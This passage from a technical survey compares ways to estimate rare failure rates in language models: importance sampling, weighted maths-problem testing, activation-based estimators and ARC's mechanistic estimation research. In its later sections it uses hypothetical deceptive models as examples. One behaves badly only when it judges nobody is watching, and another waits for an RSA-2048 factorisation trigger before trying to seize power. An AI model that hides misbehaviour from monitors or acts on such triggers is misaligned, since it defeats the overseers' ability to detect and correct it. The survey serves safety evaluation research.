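The bottom sum depends heavily on inputs with low logits. These are common under p, but the walks are designed to avoid them. If the walks visit too few of them, the bottom sum is too small and the estimate is too high. Wu and Hilton report that the method used to estimate Z made little difference in practice, because most of the error came from other steps.

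### When each method works better

The table shows Wu and Hilton's squared errors on a log scale as typical error factors, averaged over the eight distributions. The "best constant" is the lowest error possible when giving the same answer for every target token, and it stands in for naive sampling.

| Model | Best constant | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 12.7 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 13.7 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
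| 4 layers | 14.0 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

In the benchmark, ITGIS and MHIS both generally did better than the activation-based methods. ITGIS did better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. ARC, the research group behind the benchmark, suggests in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, that larger models behave less like linear functions and depend more on how tokens interact.

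One distribution that illustrates this has prompts of the form "A for American R for Return …" that end with a random letter followed by "for", so a capable model can use the final letter together with the earlier pairs. ITGIS was typically off by a factor of 2.7 on the one-layer model and 8.5 on the four-layer model, while MHIS was typically off by factors of 4.6 and 2.7. But across all eight distributions, MHIS did better than ITGIS on only five for the four-layer model, and did worse on random Spanish, random English and capitalized Python words.

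These error factors also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Both methods often return zero for the rarest tokens because they never find an input that makes the model output them. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates x to a·xᶜ + b before scoring, choosing a, b and c to fit the true probabilities of the other target tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that a real tester wouldn't have those probabilities, and without them the estimates of zero would stay at zero.

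Both methods also need p(x), which is easy to calculate here because the tokens are independent. For realistic text, Wu and Hilton suggest using the output of another generative model as the input distribution. That model's token probabilities would supply p(x), but the estimate would then apply to its imitation of users' requests, which may be least accurate for the unusual requests that matter most.

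### Finding clusters in maths problems

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied weighted testing to larger models and more natural text. ("Five nines" means 99.999% reliability.) They replaced the names and numbers in nine school maths problems with blanks, then filled the blanks to generate about 100,000 versions of each problem. A formula gives the correct answer to every version. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A version counts as a failure if the majority vote among a model's K answers is wrong or tied.

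The failures were concentrated in particular input values. In a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 possible values for that blank. The model would work out 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the ratio had a 1 for cups of water, which led it to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. In a problem about fruit harvests, 81% of Gemini's failures involved the number 35, and it often got 35 × 43 wrong.

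To exploit this, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues also used to tune their steering. All the possible values for each blank start equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the method draws a set of versions, finds the failures and calculates the weighted share of them that had each value. It then moves the proposal's probabilities a tenth of the way toward those shares.

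This learning is fairly gradual. After ten rounds, 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of each blank's distribution still comes from the original uniform distribution. If one fraction were responsible for every failure, the probability of choosing it would rise from 1 in 31 to about 66%, roughly a 21-fold increase. With several such blanks, these increases can multiply.

The proposal treats the blanks as independent, so, like ITGIS, it works well when there is one bad combination, such as 35 × 43, but poorly when there are many unrelated ones. As a safeguard, 10%, 30% or 50% of the final versions come from the original distribution, which limits the weights to 10, 3.3 or 2 respectively.

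### How much the clusters save

The largest reduction in runs was for Gemini on the fruit problem, where naive sampling needed 156 times as many runs to get an equally narrow confidence interval. With K at its highest setting for each model and a 10% share of ordinary versions, 17 combinations of model and problem had enough failures to measure. The median reduction across them was a factor of 4.6, and apart from the 156, none was above 17.2.

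The savings also depend on the definition of failure. For Gemini on the fruit problem, the saving was 1.06 with four votes, 2.75 with eight and 156 with sixteen. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the errors that the model makes consistently, which are the ones that cluster. A product that gives each user a single answer makes both kinds of error, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may help less there. (They count each version as one run, however many answers it takes.)

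The reported savings also come from the best settings among those whose 99% intervals contained the true failure rate about 99% of the time. A tester can't choose settings that way without knowing the true rate.

Despite the title, none of the measured failure rates was close to one in 100,000. The lowest was 17 in 100,000, which is between three and four nines of reliability. The estimates were still precise enough to separate models that would look identical on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem, with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen 0.061%.

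The method reduces to naive sampling when a model never fails, because a round without failures leaves the proposal unchanged. This happened for ten combinations of model and problem. Kim and colleagues gave them an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, the standard result for no failures in a million independent runs. But these runs reused stored answers to about 100,000 versions, so they were not a million independent trials and the bound looks too tight.

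The other methods in this section use weaker agents, a graded score or the model's gradients for guidance instead, so they can produce a heavily weighted test even when nobody has seen the model fail.

### What a weighted test with no failures proves

If such a test finds no failures, the weighted estimate is zero. The usual confidence interval is uninformative because it is calculated from the spread of the weighted failures and so has zero width. None of the studies above gives an upper bound for this case, but combining the 3/n rule with the earlier bound based on the largest weight gives one.

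Let w_max be the largest weight that any failing input could have, including failing inputs nobody has found. P(J) is then at most w_max times the failure rate under q. If n independent draws from q produce no failures, that rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so **P(J) is below about 3·w_max/n**. The same argument works for inputs that fail only some of the time.

The table applies this to 10,000 draws.

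| What the tester knows about q | w_max | 95% upper bound on P(J) |
|---|---|---|
| It is the ordinary distribution (naive sampling) | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| It makes every failing input at least 1,000 times likelier | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| It includes a 10% share of ordinary inputs, and nothing else is certain | 10 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

The last two rows could describe the same test with the same results. If the tester trusts the search to cover every kind of failure, the bound is 1,000 times tighter than naive sampling's, but if the tester trusts only the 10% share, it is the 30/n bound described earlier, which is ten times looser than naive sampling's.

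The assumption in the second row is stronger than it may look. Consider all the inputs that q makes at least 1,000 times likelier. Their total probability under q can't exceed 1, so their total probability under p can't exceed 0.001. To claim the tighter bound, the tester has to assume that the other 99.9% or more of ordinary use contains no failures at all. The same goes for any other factor: **a bound k times tighter than naive sampling requires ruling out failures in at least 1 − 1/k of ordinary use, without relying on the test to do so.**

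Sometimes a tester has good reason to rule out failures on some inputs. Suppose the failure is that an agent deletes a production database, and only one session in 1,000 gives the agent permission to delete anything. If the permission system works, the other sessions can't fail. The tester can draw 10,000 sessions from those with the permission, and if none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate across all sessions is 3 × 10⁻⁷. This method requires only the share of sessions with the permission, without a learned proposal or weights for individual inputs.

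A predictor trained on past failures is a much weaker reason, because it shows where known kinds of failure tend to occur but gives little evidence about whether other kinds exist. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) warns that importance sampling on black-box systems can give estimates that are too low without any diagnostic revealing the error. When the test finds no failures, there are no weights to inspect.

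A tester in this position can report two bounds instead of one. Suppose 9,000 draws come from a suspicious 0.1% of traffic, sampled in proportion to how often each input occurs there, and 1,000 come from ordinary traffic. If none fail, the probability that a random input from all traffic is in the suspicious part and fails is below about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the probability that it is elsewhere and fails is below about 0.3%. (Each bound has 95% confidence on its own.) The overall failure rate could therefore still be close to 0.3% if the search targeted the wrong inputs.

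## Estimating from activations without finding a failure

All the search methods above need to find failing inputs, and some failing inputs are practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash function scrambles any input into a string of fixed length, here 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from the string. Suppose the model fails only when it outputs one particular string. Finding an input that produces that string would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of failure as zero. But the outputs behave like random strings, so the probability of each is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷.

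The same reasoning works for failures common enough to matter. If a model misbehaves whenever the hash of a request begins with 30 zero bits, it fails about once in a billion requests. Searching for a failure is no better than trying inputs at random, because changing one character changes the whole hash. Someone who understands how the model works can calculate the failure rate without finding a failure.

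Activation-based estimation is a similar approach for neural networks. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, records some of its activations, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates the probability that activations drawn from that distribution would lead to a failure. The sample doesn't need to contain any failures, but the tester has to specify exactly which activations count as failures, and the fitted distribution has to be accurate far from the data.

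### The Gaussian baseline

The simplest activation-based method in Wu and Hilton's benchmark records each input's margin, which is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The model fails when the margin is above zero. If the margins average −12 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is six standard deviations above the average, and the failure probability under a normal distribution is about 10⁻⁹.

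This method, Gaussian Logit Difference, depends entirely on the margins following a bell curve six standard deviations out, where there is no data. Wu and Hilton include it as a baseline, using a slightly different formula with constants fitted to the true probabilities.

### Making n² samples out of n

Their main activation-based method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), makes a weaker assumption. It has five steps.

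1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activation each time. In these models it is a list of 512 numbers, which the model multiplies by a fixed matrix to get the logits.
2. Whiten the activations, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two perpendicular directions are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened activation that would make the target token win. If the activations followed a multidimensional bell curve, this would be the likeliest failing activation.
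4. Split each recorded activation into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*.
5. Combine every *a* with every *b*, including those from different inputs, and report the share of the n² combinations in which the target token wins.

With n = 65,536, the last step covers about 4.3 billion combinations, but QLD doesn't have to check each one. For a given *b*, the values of *a* that make the target win form a single interval, so QLD can sort the *a* values and count how many fall inside it.

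For example, suppose a failure occurs only when *a* and *b* are both unusually high, and each is that high on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the failure probability is 10⁻⁸. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain six or seven high values of each, but almost certainly no input with both. Pairing every *a* with every *b* gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 fail, so the estimate is 10⁻⁸.

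**QLD is accurate only if *a* and *b* are independent, but whitening just makes them uncorrelated.** Suppose 1% of inputs with a high *a* also have a high *b*, which is 100 times the usual rate. The true failure probability is then 10⁻⁶, but QLD's estimate is still about 10⁻⁸. Inputs where both are high are too rare to affect the correlation much, and 94% of samples of this size would contain none, so the tester would usually have no warning.

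The method also works best when both parts contribute about equally to the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent bell-curve variables. If the failure depends on both equally, QLD needs around p^(−1/2) samples to get a positive estimate of a probability p, or about 32,000 for p = 10⁻⁹. The number rises to around p^(−5/9), or 100,000, if one variable matters twice as much as the other, and to a billion, the same as naive sampling, if only one matters.

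### Input search won the first comparison

The table shows how the methods ranked in Wu and Hilton's tests, using the same typical error factors as before. "Best search method" is the better of ITGIS and MHIS for each model.

| Model | Best constant | Gaussian baseline | QLD | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 12.7 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 2 layers | 13.7 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14.0 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 5.3 |

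QLD was more accurate than the Gaussian baseline, which was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. But by this measure QLD wasn't the most accurate method for any of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. Many more samples improved its accuracy only up to a point, and it remained less accurate than the search methods. An uneven split between *a* and *b* should stop mattering with enough samples, so Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption is what limits QLD's accuracy.

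The comparison is somewhat unfair to QLD for two reasons. First, QLD's public code had a bug, and its results improved when others later fixed it. Second, the adjustment described earlier, which used the true probabilities, helped the search methods by replacing their many estimates of zero.

### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu, July 2026) removes that adjustment and introduces another activation-based method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). GA-AMLS uses the splitting procedure described earlier, but makes its small changes to activations instead of inputs. This avoids both difficulties that splitting has with text, because activations are easy to change slightly and the tester doesn't need to know p.

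The method first fits a distribution, called the prior, to whitened activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs. The prior treats the 512 coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has much heavier tails. For example, a value above 8 has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ under a standard bell curve and about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ under the Student-t distribution that Parulekar and Liu use.

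GA-AMLS then starts with 2,000 real activations. In each round, it keeps the 40% with the highest margins, copies them, and tries 900 small changes to each copy. The changes are random but biased toward activations that are more likely under the prior. The rule for accepting changes also uses the prior in place of the input distribution.

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁷ takes about 18 rounds, or some 32 million attempted changes. This is feasible because checking a margin requires running only the last step of the model. Even so, GA-AMLS took about 400 seconds per target token on the two-layer model, compared with 72 for ITGIS, 132 for MHIS and 1.3 for QLD.

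Both activation-based methods can count activations that no input would produce. QLD can combine parts that never occur together, and GA-AMLS can move away from activations the model would compute. Fitting the prior to real activations makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it.

### The ranking depends on the cost of guessing too low

Parulekar and Liu score the estimates with a family of penalties. If the true probability is q and the estimate is x, the penalty is

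q^(α−2) · ∫ from q to x of (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, so there is no need to adjust the estimates first. The setting α controls how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. At α = 1.5 the two are equally bad, while at α = 2 guessing too low is worse, and the gap grows with the size of the error. These are the penalties when ε is negligible:

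| Estimate | Penalty at α = 1.5 | Penalty at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

Changing α reverses the ranking of the two activation-based methods. The next table gives their average penalties over the eight input distributions, computed with the corrected QLD code.

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
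|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD's estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is more accurate on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low. At α = 1.5 it therefore does better than QLD on two models and about as well on the third. At α = 2 its low estimates dominate the average, and it does worse than QLD on all three.

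Neither method is accurate in absolute terms. A method that was wrong by a factor of about 110 every time would have an average penalty of 17 at α = 1.5, the best result in the table. (The average gives a lot of weight to the worst estimates, so most were probably closer than that.)

The search methods came last in nearly all of these comparisons. Their average penalties at α = 1.5 were between 225 and 707, mainly because they often returned zero. So input search did better in the earlier comparison partly because of the adjustment that used the true probabilities.

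The advantage of GA-AMLS over QLD is also less clear than it looks in the table. When Parulekar and Liu removed the rarest tokens, whose true probabilities are the least certain, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. It still did better on tokens that appeared between 50 and 199 times, which are rare but have reasonably well-measured probabilities.

For a release decision, guessing too low is usually the worse mistake, which favours QLD because it tends to guess too high. But its estimates are not upper bounds. On random hexadecimal text with the two-layer model, QLD's average penalty at α = 2 was about 14,600. Guessing too high can't produce a penalty that large, so at least one estimate must have been more than 14,000 times too low.

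### A wrong prior gives a consistent wrong answer

GA-AMLS also did worst on hexadecimal text. To investigate, Parulekar and Liu varied how heavy the prior's tails were and re-estimated the probabilities of 12 target tokens on the two-layer model. The number of estimates that were more than 1,000 times too low was zero with the heaviest tails, one with the default setting, six with lighter tails, and 11 with a normal distribution. The choice made much less difference on Python text and English words.

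The default prior's assumption of independence was also part of the problem. With a prior whose tails were as heavy as the default's but whose extreme values tended to occur together, the one severe underestimate on hexadecimal text disappeared. This test was small, with one run per token, but it suggests that the prior caused the underestimate.

The usual checks on the random walk didn't reveal the problem. The method accepted about the intended share of changes, even in runs whose estimates were far too low, and the activations seemed to move around enough within each round.

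Repeating the estimate wouldn't have helped either. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in its errors on a log scale. **A tester could run GA-AMLS five times, get almost the same answer each time and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000.** The error comes from the prior, which every run shares, while the spread between runs reflects only the procedure's randomness.

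A tester can check the prior where failures are common enough to count, and Parulekar and Liu chose the prior's tails using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. But applying the prior to rarer failures is another extrapolation, since a prior that works at 10⁻⁴ may not work at 10⁻⁸.

### Following a distribution through the network

Both methods fit a distribution to the last activation and ignore how the model produced it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has the more ambitious aim of deriving the distribution from the model's weights. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) sets out the basic approach.

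The essay assumes that a "catastrophe detector", itself a neural network, decides whether an output counts as a failure. Whether anyone can build a good enough detector is a separate problem. Connecting the detector to the end of the model makes one larger network, which outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester describes the distribution of inputs, then approximates the resulting distribution of activations after each layer in turn, through to the final output. In the simplest version, the tester approximates each layer's distribution as a multidimensional bell curve, described by its averages and covariances.

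This could reveal the risk of failures that appear in no sample. Suppose the detector flags an output only if 20 internal features are all high, and each is high on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the failure probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could find such a failure by searching, but one could estimate its probability by measuring how often each feature is high.

ARC considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. First, it doesn't keep track of how the model computed each value. For example, a network's first layer might compute some complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer might compute the same function again and check that the two answers match. The answers always match, but if the function is too complicated for the estimator to relate to the input, the estimator treats them as independent coin flips and estimates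 that they match half the time.

The second problem is deciding which combinations of activations the fitted distribution should include. If it includes combinations that no input can produce, a model that checks its own activations for consistency will seem to fail those checks sometimes, though it never does. If it includes only combinations that real inputs produce, the estimate is the exact failure rate for some set of inputs. That rate can be above zero only if the set contains a failure, so the tester still has to search for one.

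ARC's proposed way out is to stop describing a full distribution and keep track only of summary properties, such as averages and correlations.

### Matching sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is a conjecture that, for any network, some method that reasons from the network's structure can estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computing. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average output is the failure probability.

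The method can use an "explanation" of the network, which may be about as large as the network and need not make sense to a person. ARC hopes a computer could build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

ARC calls such methods "mechanistic", but has no formal definition of the term. Its example is a network that takes n yes-or-no inputs. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate an average of about 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no structural reason to expect the untested inputs to behave like the tested ones.

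ARC aims to match sampling, even though sampling estimates rare failures badly, because it expects a method that does as well as sampling on networks with no useful structure to do much better on networks that have some. For example, if a failure requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows about this structure can estimate that probability with about three million samples, while naive sampling needs about 10¹⁸.

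### Random networks

ARC achieved the goal for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each number. The weights are random, and so are the inputs, which follow a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network, given its weights.

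Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks summary numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and updates them layer by layer, without running the network on any input. The update for a matrix multiplication carries forward errors from earlier layers but adds no new ones, while the update for the fixed function is approximate. Tracking higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate on wide networks but takes more computation.

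Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions, the method reaches any small enough target error with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. They also tested it on networks with 256 neurons per layer. With the same amount of computation, its squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for four. For eight hidden layers, the version that used the most computation did worse than sampling.

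Cumulant propagation was tested on rare events by replacing the last function in a four-layer network with one that outputs 1 if its input is above 3, and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of crossing that threshold. Sampling with the same computing budget as cumulant propagation allows about 5,700 runs of the network, so for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700, guessing zero gives a smaller squared error than sampling. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, about 2 × 10⁻⁶. It beat sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁸.

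This is much better evidence for the general idea than QLD's results, but random MLPs are very different from trained language models. A language model has many more layers, uses attention to move information between tokens, and takes realistic text as input. The most important difference is that training makes the weights far from random. As ARC's tail-risk essay acknowledges, treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its failure probability.

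Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder, but they leave this to future work. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. Even for random networks, nobody knows whether methods like these can match sampling when the network is very deep, or when it is narrow and the estimate must be very precise. ARC is still trying to improve its methods for random networks, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest for better algorithms on random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

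### Correlations that the model doesn't contain

David Matolcsi, a former ARC employee, gives the most detailed criticism of ARC's plan in *Low Probability Estimation*. He first objects that the model doesn't contain some of the necessary information.

Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the three properties are independent, the failure probability is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on how often the properties occur together in the prompts people write, which can't be determined by studying the model's weights.

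According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that this is acceptable because the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, the method should detect that in the weights. If it hasn't, the estimate doesn't need to account for the correlation. The reply makes some sense for a model that is deliberately waiting for an opportunity to cause harm, since it can't plan around a correlation it doesn't know about.

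Matolcsi considers the reply reasonable, but points out that accepting it means giving up on most ordinary uses. A model probably contains no information about how often users will accidentally trigger some odd behaviour, so an estimate that is only as good as the information in the model would be useless for predicting it. He writes that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what it means for an estimate to match what the training process "knows".

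### Common causes

Correlations inside the model can also make the estimate far too low. Suppose a model will misbehave only after ten separate checks suggest that nobody is watching, and each check passes on 1% of inputs. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of 10⁻²⁰. But if all ten checks respond to the same thing, such as a missing monitoring message, they pass together and the true probability is about 1%. Each additional check of this kind would lower the estimate by another factor of 100 while leaving the true probability about the same.

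This is serious because the pattern is likely to be common in capable models, which often combine many pieces of evidence about one underlying fact. Assuming independence can also make an estimate too high. A model might be willing to write instructions for a weapon in a story, and able to write accurate instructions in other contexts, but never do both at once. Multiplying the two probabilities would then give a nonzero estimate for a failure that never happens.

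ARC knows about this problem, as its example of the network that computes the same function twice shows. It proposes considering all the layers together, so that the method can detect when two of them depend on the same thing. The explanation would record the correlations that training produced, and the method would treat everything else as random. If that worked, it would account for the ten checks, because training would have created them. So far, nobody has a method that does this for a trained language model.

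### Triggers that no test distribution contains

A third objection concerns a model that behaves well until it sees one particular input. Matolcsi uses an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. A model could behave perfectly until it sees the two primes, then try to seize power. It could easily check them by multiplying, but a tester couldn't include them in a test without finding them first.

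If the test distribution contained random primes of the right size, the chance of drawing a correct one would be around 10⁻³⁰⁰. An estimation method could report this number exactly and the estimate would still be useless, because once someone factored RSA-2048 and published the result, the probability of the model receiving the trigger would be close to 1.

This is an extreme case of the shift in p described at the beginning. In the hash example, the tester can work out how often an output occurs under a known distribution of inputs by reasoning about the structure. Here, the tester wants to know what will happen under a future distribution, and better reasoning about the current one doesn't help.

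ARC acknowledges the problem. In its tail-risk essay, it proposes that if a model contains information that it will eventually encounter a certain input, the estimate should take that information into account. Another option, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, is to monitor the model in use for behaviour with unusual internal causes. This doesn't require predicting the trigger. Matolcsi thinks nobody has yet proposed a way for probability estimation itself to handle such triggers.

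### Long outputs

Matolcsi's biggest worry is that the task may be too hard. His example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". It could reach that ending through a huge number of stories, each very unlikely, and he doesn't see how anyone could add up all their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there.

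The experiments described above avoid this difficulty because QLD and GA-AMLS estimate the probability of a single token, and whether the model outputs that token depends only on the final activation. For an output of 100 tokens, the model runs at least 100 times, and each run depends on the tokens chosen before it. An estimator that loses a little accuracy at every layer would lose it over 100 times as many layers, plus those of the catastrophe detector.

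ARC replies that it doesn't need precise estimates. The tail-risk essay argues that a catastrophic action is too complicated for a well-meaning model to take by accident, whereas a model only pretending to be well-meaning will sometimes mistakenly take one during testing. Its probability of doing so might be tiny, but should be much higher than the well-meaning model's. A method that was wrong by a factor of a million could therefore still tell the two apart if the gap between their probabilities was large enough.

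This lowers the standard considerably, but it works only if the errors are smaller than the gap, and we don't know how large either would be. The errors may also differ between the two models. If a deceptive model relies on many related checks, assuming independence gives an estimate that is far too low.

Matolcsi also replies that if the aim is to learn how likely a scheming model thinks its opportunity is, the answer lies in the model's planning, and following distributions through its layers seems like the wrong way to find it. The task then becomes getting a model to reveal what it knows, an older problem that ARC has also worked on but not solved.

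### Why ARC still prefers these methods for training

Activation-based methods have a weaker record than search, but they have the potential advantage that developers could use them to make failures rarer as well as to estimate their probability. If the estimated failure probability changes smoothly with the model's weights, developers can train the model to lower that estimate.

Wu and Hilton point out that doing this with importance sampling is essentially the same as adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. If the search finds no failures, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on. An activation-based estimate can be above zero even when nobody has found a failure. In the Gaussian baseline, for example, training could lower the estimate by pushing the average margin further below zero or by making the margins vary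 less.

Training could therefore reduce the risk from inputs that nobody can find. The red team would only have to describe a distribution of inputs with relatively high estimated risk, rather than produce a failing input. Matolcsi finds this idea promising and thinks experiments with much simpler tools would be worthwhile. But he expects that without a known failure, it would be hard to describe a distribution that contains only realistic inputs and on which the model might fail.

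He also warns that training against an imperfect estimate can make the estimate worse, because the easiest way to lower it may be to exploit the estimator's mistakes. With QLD, the weights could change so that *a* and *b* were each high less often but were more likely to be high together. The estimate would fall even if the true failure probability didn't. Developers would need another way to check the result, because the estimate would no longer be good evidence.

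In the only demonstration of training in these studies, Wu and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16, using cumulant propagation instead of samples. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random networks and the smaller network became less random as it learned. The experiment measured how closely the smaller network imitated the larger one, not whether this kind of training makes rare failures rarer.

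## Whether the label-error floor disappears or moves

Every method so far needs a judge or a fixed rule to decide which outputs are failures. If a judge has a false-positive rate of 10⁻³, counting flagged outputs can't measure a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. Better sampling changes where the judge's errors enter the estimate and can make their effect much smaller, but this usually requires an assumption about which outputs can fail.

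No published study applies all of these methods to the same judge, so the worked examples here are illustrations. Unless stated otherwise, they use the earlier judge (f = 10⁻³, m = 0.2) and a failure probability θ of 10⁻⁶.

### What reweighting does to false alarms

Importance sampling corrects for the proposal but not for the judge. An acceptable output that the judge wrongly flags gets the weight p/q, just as a real failure does. On average, the weighted estimate is therefore

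E_q[w · 1_J] = P(J) = (1 − m)θ + f(1 − θ)

For this judge that is 0.0010008, exactly the flagged share under naive sampling. The same holds when a tester reweights inputs instead of answers.

A single run usually looks very different. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 answers, 10% from the original model and the rest from an amplified model that almost never writes ordinary, acceptable answers. Each ordinary answer then has a weight of about 10. Suppose also that the judge raises false alarms only on ordinary answers. The run contains about 100 ordinary answers, so the expected number of false alarms is 0.1.

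About 90% of runs will therefore contain no false alarm. If the amplified model covers the real failures well, those runs give an estimate near 8 × 10⁻⁷, the probability of the failures that the judge catches. In most of the other runs, a single false alarm adds 10/1,000, or 10⁻², which makes the estimate about 10,000 times too high. The average contribution of false alarms is 0.1 × 10⁻² = 10⁻³, which is f. **The floor is still there on average, but nine runs in ten show no sign of it.**

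Those nine runs are close to the right answer only because they missed the false alarms. They could miss real failures in the same way. If the model also failed with probability 10⁻³ in a way that looked like an ordinary answer, about 90% of runs would contain no example of it, and in those runs the tester would still report 8 × 10⁻⁷.

False alarms among the amplified answers matter much less. If their weights are around 10⁻⁵, ten of them add only 10⁻⁷ to the estimate. The judge's accuracy therefore matters most on the answers the model ordinarily writes, which the tester has mostly avoided sampling.

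When a run contains a flagged answer with a weight of 10, someone will probably read it carefully and remove the flag if the answer is acceptable. This is reasonable if people reread every flagged answer to the same standard, but if they reread only those that make the result look bad, their mistakes can only lower the estimate.

### Estimates below any measured error rate

Some published estimates are far below any measured false-positive rate. The lowest mentioned so far comes from Angell and colleagues, who estimated a harm probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the same request.

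P(J) includes false alarms, so it can't be lower than about f. If P(J) really is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², the judge wrongly flags at most one in 200 billion of Phi-4's acceptable answers to this request. Confirming that with the 3/n rule would take 600 billion acceptable answers with none flagged.

It could still be true. A model that nearly always refuses tends to use similar words each time, and a judge is very unlikely to call a plain refusal harmful. The judge in this study gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and an answer counts as harmful only at 0.75 or above, so a small error in scoring a refusal wouldn't make it count as harmful.

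The study's counts partly support this. For 72.9% of the requests, the judge flagged none of Phi-4's 10,000 answers. If the judge was equally likely to wrongly flag any acceptable answer, that probability could be at most about 3 × 10⁻⁵, even if every flag in the experiment was wrong. This is much lower than 10⁻³, but still six million times the estimate.

The more worrying errors involve answers that neither refuse nor help. Suppose Phi-4 answers this request once in 10,000 times by discussing how people demean each other, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of those discussions. These false alarms have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a million times the estimate. A thousand answers from a model steered toward harm might include no such discussion. We don't know how often Phi-4 writes such discussions, so it is safest to read 5.0 × 10⁻¹² as the estimated probability of the kinds of harmful answer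 that the steered model wrote.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges like theirs make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that the judge doesn't detect.

### What the tester gains

Weighted sampling requires fewer judged outputs, so people can spend more time on each one. At ten minutes each, one person could read 1,000 outputs in 167 hours, while 10⁸ outputs would take 1,900 years without a break. Angell and colleagues point out that needing fewer samples is even more useful with better judges that use more computing.

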